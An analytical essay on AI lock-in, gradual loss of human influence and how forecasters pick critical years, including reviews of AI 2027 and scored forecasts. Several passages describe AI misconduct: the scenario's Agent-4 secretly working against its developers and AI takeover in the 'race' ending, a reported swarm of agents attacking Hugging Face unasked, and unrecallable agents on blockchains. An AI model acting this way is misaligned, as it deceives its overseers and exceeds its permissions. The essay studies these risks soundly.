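Options would close most completely if the world reached a state that nobody could ever change. *AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make this technically feasible. People could preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values without loss. They could also build AI-run institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Unlike a railway gauge, which lasts because changing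 it is expensive, such an institution would have to last by defeating any attempt to change it.

This argument about persistence is fairly strong, since exact copies of a goal need not drift as human institutions do when one generation replaces another. It does not require self-reinforcing feedback, because the institution would only have to correct errors and return to the same state. But it doesn't show how the world would reach lock-in. Riedel's own definition of global lock-in, which *What is lock-in?* reproduces, requires a single decision-maker at the highest level, with values that never change and authority over all life that originated on Earth. A tipping point would also require a threshold beyond which one actor's power reinforced itself until no rival remained. Showing that AGI makes lock-in feasible does not establish that such a threshold exists.

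Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, counted lock-in among the weakest points in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and pointed to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and lock-in* supplies some of the missing detail, but it grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel, so it extends the same line of argument and does not check it independently.

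### A gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a sudden takeover or even a single big advance in AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that income would go elsewhere, and governments would have less reason to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on the public.

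AI companies could use their profits to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies could raise their profits further. Attempts to repair one system could also weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government, which would no longer need their taxes.

These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured the gain of any of them, so it is unclear whether their effects would fade or keep growing. Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as a question for future research.

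Kulveit and colleagues' case for irreversibility depends on how far automation goes. People have been able to strike, refuse orders or revolt because rulers needed their cooperation. Automated production and security forces would weaken all three. This is a good reason to expect the change to last if AI replaces people almost everywhere, but it does not show that partial automation would be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, though they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

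Visible effects could be misleading during the years when it is still easiest to act. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before full automation, so people would see growing prosperity during those years.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedbacks that make the problem worse and treat the public as nearly passive. He points to organised resistance to technology, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because they have different rules and institutions, so a loss of influence in one would not automatically become permanent and global.

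The examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate part of his objection about countries. They warn that states that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind, so that the strongest economies would be those where people have least say. How far such states would fall behind is an open question, and the claim that the loss of influence would be global depends on it.

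### Silicon Boundaries

*Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026), a report from the University of Oxford and the research group Theia Finance Labs, proposes limits for AI and other digital technologies. They are modeled on planetary boundaries, the limits on environmental damage that keep the Earth in a safe state. The proposed limits cover nine areas: information, social cohesion, political stability, economic participation, health, security, financial stability, rights and the environment. A silicon boundary is the level of use beyond which a technology's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. According to the report, crossing one can in some cases trigger irreversible tipping points.

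The definition describes a break-even point, which need not be a tipping point. Suppose the benefit of using AI at level u is 10u and the harm is u². Harm exceeds benefit once u passes 10, but passing 10 doesn't make use or harm keep growing on its own. If people cut their use back to 9, the benefit is 90 and the harm is 81, so benefit exceeds harm again. A tipping point requires a further mechanism, such as distrust that causes more distrust.

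Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that the science is not settled and that they do not know the level at which the harms exceed the benefits. In a diagram comparing carbon with silicon, they write 1.5 °C for global warming and question marks for screen time, digital services and computing power. Their examples mostly describe how bad a tipping point would be. They cite evidence that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26 per cent and infer that a social tipping point could be as unhealthy as turning most people into chain smokers. This evidence does not show at what point loneliness would begin to reinforce itself.

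The comparison with climate also makes the environmental side look more settled than it is. In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), the press release for the report, Thomä calls 1.5 and 2 degrees "relatively clear physical thresholds". Kopp and colleagues criticised reading a political target as a physical threshold. Thomä adds that the boundaries interact and often reinforce one another. That would be a feedback, but the report does not demonstrate one.

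One of its examples does give a concrete reason why a decision could be irreversible. Developers could deploy AI agents on blockchains or other distributed systems that nobody can switch off from a single place. If the agents caused harm, people might be unable to recall them. This could follow from the decision to release such a system, even if society has no general threshold.

The group's later publications still do not locate the thresholds. In a June brochure, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group (2026) wrote that AI deployment "is approaching thresholds", in a passage about subjects where the evidence is thin. The group's web page for the programme, *Silicon Boundaries*, lists 45 boundaries, but the researchers write there that they are still defining workable thresholds. Until they have done so, nobody can tell whether society is approaching them. The researchers also note that regulation,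 education and strong institutions can move the boundaries outwards, so people can postpone the last date for action, though they can still miss it.

### Does influence end on one date?

Kokotajlo ends his post by allowing that influence might fade over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. If so, the last date for acting depends partly on how "too late" is defined. For example, a safety measure might have a 60 per cent chance of working if people adopt it today, with each year of delay cutting the remaining chance by a tenth. If "too late" means a chance below 20 per cent, it becomes too late after about ten years, but if it means a chance below 10 per cent, it becomes too late after 17.

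Waiting does no harm until the last moment if there is a true deadline, but under a gradual decline the first year of waiting lowers the chance of helping by 6 percentage points and the eleventh by only about 2, so the early years matter most. Acting after the supposed deadline can still help. This weakens Kokotajlo's advice against slow career plans but doesn't overturn it, because work that takes fifteen years to produce results would still have some chance of helping, though a much smaller one.

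When the 2021 overshoot study came out, climate researchers worried about both misunderstandings. Peter Cox, one of its authors, feared that people who believed it was too late would give up. He told Mongabay (*Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects*, 2021) that there is "always value" in trying to slow and reverse climate change, even after crossing a threshold. Another researcher, Lade, worried that readers would conclude they could safely wait for a century or more.

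Specific options can still end on a particular day. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can no longer withhold them, because anyone may have a copy and the company cannot get them all back. Governments could still regulate what firms do with the model, and researchers could build defences against its misuse, but both would probably take more effort than withholding the weights would have.

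## How do forecasters choose the critical years for AI?

If influence over AI fades gradually, a forecaster who names a critical year has to compare what people could achieve by acting then with what they could achieve by acting earlier or later. Forecasters have used four methods to choose these years. They extend a trend to a milestone and count back, write a scenario that contains a decision, rely on expert judgement, or look for the events that would most change an estimate of risk.

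### Counting back from a milestone

The simplest method is to estimate when a trend will reach some level and subtract the time needed to respond. A popular trend for AI is METR's measure of the longest software task, in human working time, that AI can complete. METR found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario, used this finding to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

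A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the shape of the trend. If AI could handle one-hour tasks in April 2025, when the scenario came out, and a superhuman coder must handle tasks of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, then the length of tasks AI can handle must double about eleven times.

| Time per doubling | Months needed | Milestone | Latest start for a two-year response |
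|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 77 | September 2031 | September 2029 |
| 4 months | 44 | December 2028 | December 2026 |
| 4 months at first, then 14% less each time | 23 | March 2027 | March 2025 |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose March 2027, assuming the trend would keep speeding up. By a rough calculation, the last date to start a two-year response had passed a month before they published. They also said they were very unsure what length of task would be enough.

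The method gives the date of a milestone, but the point of no return may come well before or after it. The method also treats the forecast as a single date, whereas Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) uses probabilities. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to write, publish and have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation dramatically) over the same period at about one in five. A new book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have with no deadline.

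### Writing a scenario with a decision in it

*AI 2027* turns the trend into a story about who would have to decide what, and when. Its five authors wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, it assumes that AI noticeably speeds up AI research, and it expresses this as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

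| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do all coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outdo any human at AI research | 50 |

The forecasters dated the later steps by estimating how long each would take if only people worked on it, then dividing by the speed-up. With a tenfold speed-up, a step that would take people four years takes less than five months. This is why so many events fall in the second half of 2027.

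In September of that year, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee to run the company jointly with its managers. The concerned researchers want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, because it may be pursuing its own goals and years of progress are happening in weeks. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged the rival or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The story then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and the AI systems take over.

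The race ending of AI 2027 was written first, and a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises was added later. October 2027 is therefore where the two stories diverge, not a calculated last date for useful action. The scenario includes earlier chances to act. In February the president decides against nationalising the company, and in August China is interested in an arms-control treaty but American diplomats are not.

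Someone who thought the October decision came too late would choose one of those earlier moments as critical. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, supports this kind of view. It calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better of the two choices.

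The decision also depends on how close the competitors are. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals that trail it by only one month. If it paused for a few months, it would lose its lead over them as well as over its foreign competitors.

*AI 2027* gives much more precise dates than the forecast behind it supports. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. They also thought the changes it sets in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking about ten weeks or five years. Writing a scenario is useful mainly because its authors have to state who decides, what those people know at the time and what they would give up with each option. Using several scenarios reduces the dependence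 on one path. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five, which differ mainly in whether AI research speeds up quickly and whether one developer dominates, and each has two endings. A planner can then look for measures that would help in more than one of them.

### Expert judgement

Experts often name a critical period without showing a calculation. In a December 2025 interview, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that people would have to decide, sometime between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their successors on their own. His range is for a decision, while most experts estimate when AI will reach a certain capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted by Ord, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, Amodei said a similar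 level of capability would "almost certainly" arrive no later than 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. These forecasts are for different events, so only part of the gap between them reflects disagreement.

People inside AI companies are worth listening to because they see results first. But they also have a commercial interest in how the public sees their products, and outsiders cannot check their unpublished reasoning. Their views can also change quickly. In January 2026, Amodei still described transparency laws as the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

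Surveys depend less on one person's judgement, but they don't give a narrow range of dates. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers that Ord cites, the combined forecast shortened by about 30 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and the middle 80 per cent of the probability still ran from years to centuries.

Ord argues that many people who seem to disagree are describing different parts of similar forecasts. His main example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

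| US presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current | 28% |
| Next | 35% |
| The one after | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone worried about the least prepared case would call 2028 critical, while someone asked for an even-odds date would say 2030. An official who planned only for the most likely term would ignore outcomes that have a 65 per cent chance in the forecast. Kokotajlo gives a 37 per cent chance to the last two rows alone, so even on these numbers a book that takes five years would keep more than a third of its value.

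### Which events would change a risk estimate?

Conditional forecasting starts from an outcome that matters and works back to the events that would make it more or less likely. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this method at the Forecasting Research Institute by interviewing 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would considerably change that estimate. The interviewers had planned to ask about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but they let participants choose their own years because the planned ones poorly suited people who expected rapid progress.

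The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated how much they would learn from the answer to each one. The rating depends on how far an event would change an estimate of the risk and on how likely the event is.

| Event | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 23% | 3% | 3.6 points |
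| B | 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.9 points |

Event B would be more alarming, but asking about Event A is more useful because the answer is much more likely to be informative. McCaslin and colleagues used a more complex measure, the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that an answer would remove on average.

| Question | Year it resolves | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% |
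| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or services | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.7% |
| Developers must disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | – | 0.3% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The evidence is thin, because there were only eight raters and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Until the questions resolve, nobody can check whether people will change their minds as they predicted. Even the best question would remove only about 6 per cent of the uncertainty.

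The most informative event is also a poor guide to when to act. If it would take large-scale deaths to convince someone, the critical year may have passed by then. A question is useful for choosing a critical year only if it resolves early enough to leave time for a response, and the measure of informativeness does not reflect when a question resolves.

People also disagree about which events matter. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, another study from the institute, compared forecasters who were worried about AI with those who were sceptical. The worried group would learn most from progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, while the sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities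 were not strong cruxes. The two groups could therefore watch the same events and still choose different critical periods.

### Why waiting has advantages

Choosing a critical year involves a trade-off, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they can't foresee which changes it needs. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. George Stephenson could have built his first railways with a broader track at little cost, but he could not foresee the traffic that would make it worthwhile.

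Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) applies similar reasoning to dangers that could destroy humanity's future. His case for waiting, which he calls "nearsightedness", is that someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may find that another kind mattered more, that regulation was the better approach, or that others would have done the same work anyway. He thought it plausible that specialised research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

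Ord also describes work that benefits from an early start. Correcting a field's direction helps more before the field has grown. People trained early can use their skills for longer, and early recruits bring in others. Some research must proceed in stages, so adding people later cannot make up for a late start. Ord guessed that the first few kinds of work could be ten times as valuable if done early, so he suggested building up people, money and influence first and leaving most specialised research for later. His multiples are judgements, and they suited a time when the experts he cited gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The same reasoning favours specialised work as the danger approaches.

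In his 2026 essay, Ord warns officials against waiting until the uncertainty is gone. He expects it to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude emergency measures would be possible. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. A rule requiring companies to report their safety tests, for instance, is easier to withdraw than a ban, so a government loses less by adopting it too soon.

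### An invented example

A small model shows how these considerations combine. All its numbers are invented. A government can introduce one safety measure, which takes two years to have an effect. If it starts in year s, the measure is good enough to work with probability k(s), which rises as researchers learn more. The measure must take effect before the point of no return, in year T. The value of starting in year s is therefore

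value(s) = k(s) × P(T > s + 2)

Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to fall in any year of a forecast's range, and that the range is 2028 to 2037 in one forecast and 2028 to 2031 in another.

| Start | k(s) | In time, 2028–2037 | Value | In time, 2028–2031 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.24 | 50% | **0.15** |
| 2028 | 0.40 | 70% | 0.28 | 25% | 0.10 |
| 2029 | 0.50 | 60% | **0.30** | 0% | 0 |
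| 2030 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.275 | 0% | 0 |
| 2031 | 0.58 | 40% | 0.23 | 0% | 0 |

With the longer forecast, 2029 is the best year to start. Waiting from 2028 to 2029 makes the measure 25 per cent more likely to work and cuts the chance that it comes in time by a seventh, so waiting is worthwhile. Waiting until 2030 makes it only 10 per cent more likely to work and cuts the chance that it comes in time by a sixth. With the shorter forecast, the government should start in 2027, although it knows least then.

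The best year also changes when the median stays the same.

| Change to the longer forecast | Best start | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | 0.30 |
| Point of no return between 2031 and 2034, with the same median | 2028 | 0.40 |
| Measure takes five years instead of two | 2028 | 0.16 |
| k starts at 0.30 and rises by only 0.02 a year | 2027 | 0.24 |

The median in the first two rows is the end of 2032. A planner who subtracted two years from that date would start in 2030 in both cases, for a value of 0.275. This mistake loses little value under the wide forecast but almost a third of the achievable value under the narrow one. The critical year therefore depends on the spread of the forecast, the time a response takes and the rate of learning, as well as on the median.

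The model gives the government only one attempt. If the government could start with a weak measure in 2027 and improve it as researchers learned more, acting early would have a much smaller downside. The model also leaves out the drawbacks of unnecessary measures, and including them would favour waiting.

### What would an extra year or two buy?

Amodei (2026) addressed this trade-off in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, in which he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm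 could take over the entire internet. If slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, safety researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's argument is largely about k in the invented model. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the AI models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have both abilities, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, an extra year would have raised k very little in 2023 but would raise it a lot now.

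If a slowdown delayed the point of no return by two years, whenever it would have come, the best value would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 with the longer forecast and from 0.15 to 0.30 with the shorter one. But if researchers could learn only from more capable models, the slowdown would also stop k from rising for two years. The best value would then stay at 0.30 with the longer forecast. It would still double with the shorter one, because a measure that the government adopted in 2027 would certainly have time to take effect. Amodei's argument therefore depends on researchers being able to learn a lot from current models if the danger is some way off, but hardly depends on this if the danger is very close.

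It also depends on those lessons applying to later systems. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's successor has a design so different that it may amount to a new paradigm, so lessons from Agent-4 might not carry over. Companies would also have to spend the time on safety, a condition Amodei attaches to his claim.

Amodei's plan also tries to shorten the response time. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes his conclusion that companies should set standards voluntarily while governments work on laws. His first step is to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. The second is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and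 the third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the first step and Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

The governments he needs were less receptive. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). On this view, losing the American lead is a greater danger than forgoing what safety researchers would learn in two years, so slowing down would bring the point of no return closer. In *AI 2027* the Chinese company is two months behind, and a one-year slowdown by OpenBrain alone would last six times as long as its lead. This argument is much weaker if rivals slow down too or if the real gap is larger. Romero thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

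Amodei accepts part of the objection. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. But those conditions make China less likely to cooperate. Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", in Romero's account, and the state-owned *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. These critics are concerned with who would benefit from the extra time. Some critics also suspect a commercial motive, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and is, according to Romero, one of two companies that dominate the frontier, a position an industry-wide slowdown could protect. That possible benefit is a reason to want independent estimates of how quickly safety research is progressing, though it doesn't show that Amodei's estimate is wrong.

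In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that laws should include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, but he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), criticises him from the opposite side to Trump. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz objects that he gives no argument for this. Mowshowitz also calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, k is low and may stay low for years. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 in two years of research would be a small gain from a slowdown, and the reasoning that leads Amodei to ask for a year or two would then support a much longer delay.

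## How well have dated forecasts of tipping points done?

People who plan a law or a career around a critical year rely on a forecast of that year. Forecasters have dated technological change often enough to leave a record, with some dates far too early and others far too late. The forecasts are also harder to score than they look in a list of dates.

### The World Economic Forum's 21 dates

In March 2015 a World Economic Forum council asked executives and experts from the information and communications industry when they expected 21 "tipping points" to occur, and received 816 responses. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) gives an average year for each, ranging from 2018 to 2027, and the share of respondents who expected it within ten years. The averages exclude everyone who answered "never", which biases them toward earlier dates.

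The table compares ten of the forecasts with what has happened since.

| Forecast | Average year | Expected by 2025 | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 2024 | 79% | About 74% in 2025 | Miss |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 2023 | 81% | Fewer than two-thirds | Miss |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 2026 | 78% | A few thousand among some 290 million vehicles | Miss |
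| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 2025 | 75% | AI tools help, but people conduct and sign audits | Miss |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 2025 | 81% | All 3D printing earns about a thousandth of what world manufacturing does | Miss |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 2023 | 82% | None | Miss |
| First government collects tax via a blockchain | 2023 | 73% | Ohio accepted Bitcoin from businesses in 2018 | Hit, loosely |
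| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | 86% | A San Francisco hospital opened a robotic pharmacy in 2011 | Already true |
| First city of over 50,000 with no traffic lights | 2026 | 64% | Thimphu, Bhutan's capital, had none in 2015 | Already true |
| First AI on a corporate board | 2026 | 45% | A Hong Kong investment firm announced one in 2014 | Already true, in name |

The survey's forecasts include six misses, one loose hit and three events that had arguably happened before the survey. The misses vary widely in size. Internet access was at 43 per cent in 2015 and needed to rise by more than five percentage points a year to reach 90 per cent in 2024, but it rose by about three. Driverless cars fell short by a factor of several thousand.

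The last three rows could each be graded as a hit or a miss, depending on how the wording is read. The average date for a city without traffic lights was 2026, even though respondents could choose "it has already happened". They were presumably imagining a city whose connected cars needed no lights, not a small mountain capital where police officers direct the traffic. The Hong Kong firm's algorithm had a say in investment decisions but was not a director in law.

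Thirteen of the 21 forecasts concern a share or a quantity, and all thirteen had failed by the end of 2025, with the possible exception of connected clothing. Smartwatches and wireless earphones might bring that figure past 10 per cent if they count as clothes. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. If the share of respondents who expected each item by 2025 is treated as a probability, the thirteen forecasts average 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50 per cent.

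The blockchain forecast came closest to predicting explosive growth correctly. The Forum expected 10 per cent of world output to be "stored on blockchain technology" by 2027, up from about 20 billion dollars, or 0.025 per cent. All crypto-assets together were worth about 4 trillion dollars at their peak in 2025, about 200 times the starting figure. That is still less than 4 per cent of annual world output, and market value does not measure output.

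The Forum defined tipping points as "moments when specific technological shifts hit mainstream society", which describes milestones. Eight of its items are first events and thirteen are levels to be reached, and nothing in their wording involves feedback, a threshold or persistence. Such a forecast can therefore come true without lasting change, as it did with Ohio's tax scheme, which the state closed after less than a year, when fewer than ten companies had used it.

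Smartphones have network effects, but 90 per cent adoption is a poor choice of threshold. On the standard S-curve, growth at 90 per cent is about a third as fast as at 50 per cent, and any critical mass comes much earlier. Many banks and governments already assume that their customers and citizens carry a smartphone, although global adoption is far below the Forum's figure. The forecast got the date wrong, but the social change the Forum had in mind may have happened in many countries anyway.

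### How closely has AI progress followed *AI 2027*?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put numbers and dates into their scenario, which makes it easier to grade. They graded it themselves in early 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction they calculated a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as the scenario. They estimated an overall pace of about 0.65 for 2025.

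Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on some measures and faster on others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion. Its valuation reached 500 billion dollars in October instead of June, as predicted.

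The overall score depends on how one combines these results. The 15 individual predictions average 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The forecasters preferred to average by category, because seven of the predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate. That is a good reason, but the choice changes the implied dates. Events that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would arrive at the end of 2027 at a pace of 65 per cent, in August 2027 at 75 per cent and in May 2027 at 84 per cent.

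Mistakes in the original forecast complicate the grading further. The scenario's website showed an erroneous chart of how fast the length of coding tasks would grow. Actual growth was 66 per cent of the pace shown in that chart, but 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this revision was the main reason that item scored only 17 per cent.

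By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found the scenario's account of early 2026, the spread of automated coding, "very on-point". Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario describes, and the survey chosen to measure how much the public thinks about AI showed no increase. The August estimate is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the forecasters had by then dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had done very badly.

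The forecasters published their spreadsheet and their mistakes, which is more than the Forum did, but they decided what to count without needing any outsider to agree.

### How the forecasters' own dates moved

On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Their medians were already later by the time they published, moved later still during 2025, and moved earlier again in 2026.

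| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when the company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The table therefore understates the change, since the later dates are for the harder milestone.

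Some of the movement came from data and some from judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes part of April's revision to a new version of METR's measure of task length and results from newly tested models. But Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A forecaster who can change both the threshold and the estimate of progress towards it can arrive at almost any date, even in good faith.

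On 5 November, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The largest revision came five days later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, and that this put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That scenario had been published nineteen months earlier, so on this one measure progress was running at about 126 per cent of its pace.

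Their own model had given this much acceleration a chance of less than 4 per cent, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the group. One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the November estimate, and gives a median of February 2027, three months after they published. This is a standard way to use new evidence, but it relies on a small share of the simulations from a model that had just failed a test. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They investigated the model's error but reached no firm conclusion about its cause.

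Others had underestimated the speed-up too. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below one-half. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he suggests that many people are now revising views they should have revised months earlier.

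The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite verdict on the same scenario. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI completes their own staff's tasks. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would by now complete tasks that take months, so Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold.

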